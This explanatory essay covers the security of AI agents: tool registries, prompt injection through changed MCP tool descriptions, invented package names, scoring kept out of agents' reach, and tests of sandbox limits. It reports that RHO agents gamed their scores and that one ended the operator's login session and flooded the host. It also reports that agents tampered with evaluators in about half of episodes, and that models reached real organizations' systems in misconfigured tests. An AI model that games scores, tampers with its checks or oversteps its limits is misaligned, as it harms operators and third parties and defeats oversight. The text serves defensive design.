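Agents often get their tools from MCP servers, and one server can offer many. An *MCP registry* is a catalogue of these servers. A public registry can help the drafting agent find a currency converter, but a listing shows only that somebody has published the server, so the shop still has to approve it.

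A company can keep a list of approved servers and configure its coding tools to refuse the rest. But approving a whole server also approves any tool that its operator adds later. GitHub Agentic Workflows can approve individual tools instead. In GitHub's example, an agent may use GitHub's own server to read issues, list commits and search code. Any tool that isn't on the list is blocked, including the same server's tools for deleting a repository and changing branch protection.

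This finer control takes more upkeep, since someone has to review each new tool. The shop might accept the whole server if it only looks up exchange rates, but it should list the payment server's tools one by one.

### Definitions that change after approval

An MCP server supplies its tool definitions to the agent's harness, which passes them to the model. The server's operator can therefore change a description after the shop has approved it, which makes prompt injection through the tool list possible. For example, the currency converter's description could gain an instruction to put the customer's address in the notes field. The tool would have the same name and the call would have a valid format, but an agent that followed the instruction would send out customers' addresses.

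The gateway can catch the change if its hash covers the description as well as the name and input format. It has to check the hash whenever the definitions load. According to Valente, Codex rebuilds its tool list on every turn, whereas Ark's list is fixed. A single check at the start would be enough for Ark, but in Codex it could miss a change made during a session.

An operator can also change what a tool does without changing its description. If the tool is code that the shop can download, the shop can pin it to an exact version. GitHub does this when an author turns a public Action, a reusable piece of automation, into a tool. The compiler pins the tool to one version of the Action and takes the input format from the Action's definition file.

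The shop can't pin the version of a service that runs on someone else's machines, but it can limit what it sends there. A currency converter needs only an amount and two currency codes. Removing the notes field from the registered format would have blocked the leak even if nobody had noticed the new description.

These checks will sometimes stop an agent because an operator corrected a typo. For a low-risk tool, the owner can compare the old and new definitions and approve the change in a minute. Until then, the refund agent should pass foreign-currency orders to staff.

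### Harmless tools in harmful combinations

Two tools can each be safe to approve and still be dangerous together. One might read a customer's address, and the other might send an email to any recipient. An agent with both can send the address to a stranger, even though every call will pass the gateway's checks.

Reviewing every combination of tools becomes impractical. Codex has more than 20 tools, and 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is easier to label each tool in the registry by whether it reads private data and whether it sends data outside. The gateway can then apply one rule, which bars any run that has read private data from using a tool that sends data outside.

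By default, GitHub similarly restricts writes to a public repository by an agent that has read a private one. A workflow's author can turn this protection off, but the compiler then gives a warning in ordinary mode and rejects the workflow in strict mode.

Applied literally, the rule would stop the refund agent from working, because the agent has to read an order and then write to the customer. The shop can make an exception by limiting the messaging tool to the customer in the current conversation. The agent could still send that customer somebody else's address, so the order tool needs the same limit.

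### Invented package names

A model can also invent a package name. Suppose the drafting agent decides that the refund agent needs `uk-refund-rules`, a plausible name it has made up. If nobody has published a package under that name, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker has noticed that models tend to suggest the name and has published a package under it, the same command installs the attacker's code.

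Checking that the package exists doesn't help once the attacker has published it. The kind of evidence *HarnessX* requires could even make a malicious package look safer. If the attacker's package calculated refunds correctly, the agent could paste the successful output as proof.

The shop needs a list of approved packages, with exact versions and hashes, and a package source that supplies only those. A request for an unlisted package then leads to a refusal and a missing-package report, whether or not anyone has published a package by that name. The report's reviewer should check who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether other projects rely on it.

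With an approved list, how often a model invents package names affects the number of refused requests more than it affects safety. Suppose the shop drafts 200 candidates that each request ten packages, and 1% of the names are invented, a rate assumed here for illustration. The list would refuse all 20 invented names, which would otherwise give an attacker up to 20 chances to run code in the sandbox. The shop can find its own rate by counting the refused names that don't exist, and a sudden increase after a change of model would be worth investigating.

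### Slower discovery and false assurance

Registration makes an agent wait for tools it could otherwise use at once. The results in *HarnessX* suggest that this delay would matter occasionally. Its agents could write new tools throughout, yet they adopted none in the experiments on customer-service dialogue and software repair. A colour-matching tool for online shopping fixed none of the tasks it was meant to fix, but WikiTextFetch was part of the biggest improvement in its run. However, the agents started with tools suited to each benchmark, so an agent with a poor initial set might need new ones more often.

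Agents that were free to add tools didn't always find the ones they needed quickly, either. Problems reaching web sources appeared in the first round of the WikiTextFetch run, but nine rounds passed before the agents adopted a tool to fix them.

The shop can reduce the delay by matching the review to the tool's side effects, as it does at promotion. A calculator with no network access, for example, may need only automatic checks. The drafting agent can also keep working by using a fake version of the missing tool, such as an `issue_store_credit` that the shop registers only for the test environment. Staff could then see how the store-credit feature behaves before deciding whether to build the real tool.

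More seriously, people may assume that a registered tool is safe. An agent can use an approved tool with valid arguments and still refund the wrong customer. GitHub acknowledges that its configuration determines which components exist and how they are connected, but not how those components use their connections over time.

Registration still reduces the number of things that can go wrong, but the shop should describe it accurately to its staff. For `issue_refund`, the shop could record in the registry that the tool can pay up to £50 to the current customer and doesn't check whether the complaint is true, rather than just marking it "approved". An engineer who wants to reuse the tool for another agent would then know which checks are missing.

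Approvals also go out of date. If a tool's owner leaves, people may not notice that its permissions are too broad or that the agent it was meant for no longer exists. The shop could make each entry expire after a year unless its owner renews it. The shop can use the missing-tool reports in the same review. For example, 40 requests for store credit in a year would be a good reason to consider building a tool for it, with a limit and its own broker.

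## Keeping the limits out of the candidate's reach, and testing them

A limit restricts a candidate only if the candidate can't change it. If the drafting agent can edit the registry, for example, it can approve its own tools, and the gateway will let them through.

The shop can't forbid the drafting agent to write such files, because they are part of the work. A candidate agent comes with a permission list, and a candidate environment comes with network rules and scoring code. The danger is that the shop accepts one of these files as drafted and uses it as the actual limit. This can happen without an attack, and the drafting agent may have had an innocent reason for every line, such as getting a failing test to pass.

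| Part | What the draft might contain | Effect if the shop uses it as drafted | Where the binding version belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Refunds up to £500 | The refund agent can pay ten times the intended limit | In the payment broker |
| Network rules | Access to every site | Tests can reach the real payment service | In the proxy outside the sandbox |
| Setup script | A line that adds a second network route | Programs can bypass the proxy | On the host, which controls the routes |
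| Scoring code | A mark for every refund sent | An agent that refunds everyone gets full marks | In a separate scoring system |
| Registry | An entry for `issue_store_credit`, marked as approved | The gateway allows the tool | In a registry that only tool owners can edit |

For permissions, network access and tools, the shop can treat the draft as a request. Let *R* be what the candidate requests and *L* what the shop allows. The candidate gets

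*R* ∩ *L*,

which can never contain anything outside *L*, whatever the drafting agent writes in *R*. If the draft requests refunds up to £500 and the broker allows £50, the refund agent gets £50. The candidate can still reduce its own access by requesting less.

Setup scripts often run with administrator rights before anything else starts, so the host should apply the sandbox's limits first and run the scripts inside them.

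The shop can test a drafted scoring script on agents whose correct scores it already knows. Suppose 60 of 100 sample orders deserve a refund. An agent that refunds everyone should score 60, and one that refunds nobody should score 40. If the script gives the first agent 100, the shop knows the script is faulty before using it to compare candidates. Once the shop accepts the script, it should keep the working copy where later candidates can't edit it.

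A candidate can also change a limit without editing the file that defines it. For example, if the shop generates the proxy's allowlist from the sites named in the project's package file, the drafting agent could gain access to a new site by adding a package from it. For each limit, the shop should check whether changing any file the candidate can write would change what the limit permits. NVIDIA's ban on editing configuration files in the workspace prevents one way of doing this.

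Sometimes the drafting agent will be right that a limit is badly written. It can report the problem, and the owner can change the limit separately, so that nobody approves wider network access by accident while reviewing a refund agent.

### A supervisor outside the repository

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, including its prompts, tools and core code. The agent uses each accepted change in its later work, so a change that weakened one control could make the next easier to weaken.

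The system has two parts. The first, a launcher and supervisor, starts the agent, watches its processes and can stop them all. The second, the agent's repository, holds what the agent may rewrite, such as its task loop, tools and prompts. When the operator sends the emergency stop command, the supervisor acts on it before the agent processes the message. The spending limit is also outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools can't raise it.

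The owner chooses how much of the repository the agent can change:

- In light mode, it can't edit the repository.
- In advanced mode, it can edit ordinary files but not the ones that govern its controls.
- In pro mode, it can also edit the protected files, subject to review.

Before a change takes effect, the system runs fixed checks on it and calculates its hash. A panel of AI models then reviews the change, which can't pass cleanly if too few reviewers respond. The system calculates the hash again before saving the change, and stops if the contents no longer match what the panel reviewed. This ties the verdict to an exact version, as the shop's release system does.

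The longest public deployment, an agent called Hope, had run for 161 days by August 2026. It had made 1,085 changes to its own code, and reviewers had blocked 63.5% of its recent attempts. Review can therefore stop changes, but the block rate doesn't show how many of the blocked changes were harmful or how many harmful ones got through. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no episode in which the agent resisted a shutdown, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one deployment with no comparison.

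Ouroboros also scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. However, the researchers turned off self-modification for the benchmarks, so these scores don't measure how well the controls on it work.

The design has a weakness by the shop's standard, because the review logic is in the repository that the agent edits. In pro mode the agent can propose changes to its own review rules, and the current reviewers decide whether to accept them. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that those reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. The shop should keep its review rules with the supervisor.

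The project also had a more ordinary isolation failure, in which some test runs inherited the operator's home folder, so the agent could leave files on the operator's real desktop. The researchers moved later runs to separate folders, but they say complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox than rules about file paths.

### Scoring kept apart from drafting

Faults in scoring code matter more when a system searches through many candidates and keeps the best. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to write programs that control simulated robots. In each round, an agent revises an existing program, and the system rejects the new version unless it scores higher than the old one on a small batch of tasks. The main run took 200 rounds and 6,814 evaluations, so a program that exploited a scoring fault would have had many chances to appear, and the search would have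 favoured it.

Agents cheated in the early runs. In one, the researchers told an agent to stop writing in answers to individual trials. It responded by ending the operator's remote login session and flooding the host computer with new processes. Elmaaroufi and colleagues concluded that instructions are not enough to contain an agent trying to raise a score.

They then separated the agent's workspace from the scoring system. The workspace doesn't contain the scoring source code, the lists of test trials or the instructions for the AI judge. The agent can reach the robot simulator only through a proxy that accepts listed requests. An integrity check rejects any new version that alters a protected file, such as the scoring script or the settings for the run.

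Hidden trials provide a further check. The search used 70 trials from Robosuite, a set of simulated robot tasks, and the researchers scored the chosen program on 700, including 630 it had not used. Answers hard-coded for the first 70 would have helped little on the other 630. The program succeeded in 70.0% of the 700 trials, slightly above the previous record of 68.29%. On LIBERO-PRO, a second benchmark with altered object positions and instructions, RHO succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials, against 18.17% for the strongest earlier system of its kind.

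These results show that agents can do good work without access to the scoring code. The study's four research questions all concern the robot programs, so the results don't establish how well the isolation would withstand a determined attempt to break it. All the tests were in simulation, and the programs may need adjustment before they work on real robots.

A benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen provides more direct evidence. According to a note in Elmaaroufi and colleagues' bibliography, agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of ordinary episodes. Locking the evaluator stopped this but increased median running time by 25–31%. The shop would probably accept the longer running time, because a tampered score could lead it to release the wrong refund agent.

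### Fixed categories of change

A third design lets an agent change only certain kinds of file. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system that learns from each completed task. A second agent reads the record of the task and may update five categories of material for later tasks: the safety prompt, stored lessons, skills, permission guidance and the policy for interpreting a *guard*, a model that judges whether an action is safe. This agent can write to only one folder, and its instructions forbid it to add a category or change the tools, the runtime code or the evaluator.

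The researchers tested the system on a stream of 1,024 tasks, and on 300 more with updates switched off. SHE, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, also updates its safety material.

| System | Unsafe outcomes, 1,024 tasks | Tasks completed, 1,024 tasks | Unsafe outcomes, 300 further tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHE | 24.06% | 63.93% | 29.19% |
| SafeCoEvo without retraining the guard | 17.97% | 75.20% | 7.67% |
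| SafeCoEvo | 14.01% | 76.08% | 7.67% |

The overall improvement on the 300 further tasks came from the 200 that involved attacks, where the unsafe rate fell from 20% with the original safety material to zero with the updated material. On the 100 tasks testing general safety, the rate rose from 17% to 23%. This increase of six tasks could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test learned rules on new work before relying on them.

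Cheng and colleagues measured the safety of the agent's actions, but they report no attempt to break the boundary around the five categories. The check on each update examines only its structure, so a harmful lesson in the right format would pass. The system can also edit permission guidance, which is one of the five categories. At the shop, a learning system could revise the refund agent's advice about when to ask a person, but the £50 limit has to stay in the broker.

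### Faults that stored work carries forward

A skill or template can bring an old fault into a new project. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, reports as one of its main findings that material from earlier work can become unsafe when an agent uses it more widely or gives it more authority, even if it was acceptable in its original setting.

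Suppose the shop's drafting agent can't install a package, so an engineer gives it access to an entire file-sharing site for an afternoon. The sandbox contains only made-up orders, so the risk is small. The tests pass, and the agent saves the setup as a template called "standard test environment". Three months later, another agent uses the template to test payroll software with real salary records. The template still allows access to the file-sharing site, so the agent could upload the salary records there.

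The template had worked, so it was worth keeping, but that didn't justify giving it the same network access in every project. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish permission to store something from permission to let it influence later decisions. The shop could let the drafting agent save a template as a proposal but require a separate review before another project uses it. Each new sandbox should also get its limits from the shop's current rules, so that an old template can't open the file-sharing site even if it requests access.

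This protects the network rules, but a template can also contain faulty scoring code or a mistaken instruction. Ouroboros had this kind of problem on a benchmark of learning across tasks, where some stored lessons went out of date and the agent sometimes retrieved lessons from the wrong subject. At the shop, a stored skill might still allow 30 days for refund claims after the policy has changed to 14.

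Deleting the faulty template doesn't repair the software agents have already made from it. Chen and colleagues point out that an attack needs only one successful path, while recovery must address every place where the fault could become active again. They found little evidence on how well current methods repair such descendants. The shop should record which template and skills each candidate used, so staff can find and retest the affected ones.

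### The misconfigured evaluations

An environment can also have the wrong limits from the start. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the real systems of three organizations during security evaluations. In these three incidents, of the four that Anthropic assessed, the prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment had a working connection.

Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the misconfiguration involved Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were part of the incidents, the earliest from April. It halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July after noticing suspicious transcripts, and found all three incidents the next day. Two of the organizations Anthropic reached had not detected the activity.

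Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, notes that Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of containment, unlike the OpenAI case, in which models broke out through an unknown software flaw. The fault in Anthropic's case was in the environment's definition, where one part specified that the models had no internet access, another part provided it, and nobody had confirmed that the two agreed.

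The false description may have made matters worse. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic as saying that in most cases the models held a false belief about whether the environment was real. A model that believes it has no internet access has a reason to treat any system it reaches as part of the exercise. This explains only some of the behaviour, since Hamit reports that one model carried on after recognizing that its target was probably real.

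Watching how models behave is a slow way to find such a fault. Someone who read 300 randomly chosen transcripts out of the 141,006 would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing one of the six. One attempt to open an outside web page from inside an affected environment would have revealed the connection immediately, whatever the model did.

Anthropic said it would improve its monitoring of transcripts and check outside partners' infrastructure more rigorously. The shop could also have its harness test the connection before each run and use the result to write the sentence about internet access. If the test found a forbidden connection, the run wouldn't start.

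### Testing each limit

The shop can test its other limits in the same way. For each limit, a script inside the sandbox uses dummy keys and targets to attempt a harmless action that the limit should block. It also attempts a similar action that the limit should permit. A separate test checks the release system.

| Limit | Forbidden action | Evidence of a pass | Permitted action that must still work |
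|---|---|---|---|
| No direct production changes | Add a row to a dummy database with the same access rules as the live one | The attempt fails, the row is absent, and the log records the attempt | Add a column to the sandbox's copy of the orders |
| No credentials | Ask the broker for a dummy key, then search the sandbox for it | The broker refuses and logs the request, and the search finds nothing | Make a £10 test refund through the broker |
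| No independent model calls | Send a dummy key to an imitation provider outside the sandbox, and try to connect to the real providers without a key | The proxy refuses and logs every attempt, and the imitation provider receives nothing | Send a sample complaint through the metered proxy |
| No unregistered tools | Call a dummy tool that writes one line to a file | The gateway refuses and logs the call, and the file stays empty | Call `issue_refund` for a sample order |
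| No changes to the limits | Add a harmless comment to the working network rules, registry and scoring script | Every write fails and appears in the log, and the files' hashes stay the same | Edit the draft network rules in the workspace |
| No release after rejection | Ask the release system to install a harmless candidate that a reviewer has rejected | The system installs nothing and logs the refusal | Install an accepted harmless candidate on a dummy server |

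The dummy targets have to be working when the test runs. If the imitation provider is switched off, the sandbox can't connect to it even when the network rules allow the connection. The shop should first try each forbidden action from an account that has permission, to confirm that the action can succeed.

An error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that the action was refused either. A database might add the row and then lose the connection before confirming the change, so the script should check the database itself. The log needs a separate check because if a limit blocks an action without logging it, an agent could keep looking for another way through without staff noticing.

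Jarmak recommends testing both what an agent can't do and what it can do, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the first kind of test. Jarmak also recommends accepting a configuration only if every test passes.

The script should run under the same account and with the same programs as the candidate. OpenShell, for example, can give different programs different network access, so a test with curl may not show what a Python program can reach. The original script and its results should stay outside the sandbox, because a drafting agent that could edit them could make every test appear to pass.

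The shop also needs to know that each test fails when the rule it covers is loosened. An engineer can check this by loosening one rule at a time in a spare sandbox that contains nothing valuable.

These tests are quick enough to run whenever a sandbox starts, except the release test, which the shop can run after any change to the release system. But each test tries only one way around a limit. For example, a sandbox may block an ordinary web request and still let data out through address lookups. The shop should add a test whenever an incident or a review reveals another way around a limit.

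### No failures in 300 trials

Repeating a test is most useful when the result can vary. A fixed network rule should produce the same result every time, so repeating a request 300 times adds little. The refund agent's model may respond differently to different complaints, so the shop might give it 300 complaints with injected instructions and count how often it follows the instructions.

Suppose it follows none of them. Turning around the earlier formula for clean audits gives *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure:

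*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 trials the bound is about 1%. For larger numbers of trials it is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were above 1%, the shop would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure in its 300 trials. But the rate could still be just under 1%, in which case the shop should expect nearly ten failures in the next 1,000 injected complaints, so the result doesn't justify removing the broker's limits.

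The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 complaints are 30 instructions, each worded in ten slightly different ways, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions, the shop has only 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5%.

An adaptive attacker creates a bigger problem, because the bound applies only to complaints like the ones in the test. Suppose one in 10,000 possible wordings makes the agent follow the instruction. A random test of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. An attacker who finds such a wording can send it every time, and the failure rate on those complaints could be close to 100%, even though the bound still holds for random wordings.

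SafeCoEvo's finding of no unsafe outcomes in 200 tasks has the same limitation. It would put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate of unsafe outcomes if the tasks were independent, but the tasks came from only four scenarios, and the attacks were from an existing benchmark. The finding is little evidence of how the system would withstand someone who studies it and designs an attack for it.

If the sandbox refuses a request, a drafting agent may read the error and try something else, as it would with any other bug, without being malicious. The shop should therefore also give skilled testers, or another AI agent, time to look for ways around the limits in a sandbox that contains only dummy data. Even if they find nothing, the shop can't calculate a failure rate from their attempts, because they chose each one after seeing the results of the last.

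### Evidence from public projects

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a study of public agent projects, tries to measure controls of this kind. It rates a release of an agent from zero to seven stripes, based on 40 capabilities such as protecting secrets and controlling actions with serious consequences. A release can earn up to two stripes from its code and documentation, but needs evidence from actual runs to earn more.

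The researchers applied the scale to 30 public agent projects written in Python. Seventeen earned one stripe and one earned two. They couldn't determine a level for the other 12 because the AI judges hadn't seen the necessary files.

Some of the 30 projects may still have effective limits. The researchers examined only code and documentation, so no project could have earned more than two stripes, however good its sandbox was. The stripes also cover much more than the shop's four limits, and a project's level doesn't show which of those limits it meets.

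The ratings are not very stable either. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when the researchers changed the evidence, only 11 of 22 did. Naik and colleagues also revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they say the findings describe the rating method, not the quality of the projects. The share of public agent projects that enforce all four limits is therefore still unknown. Measuring it would require running each project and trying forbidden actions like those in the shop's test table.
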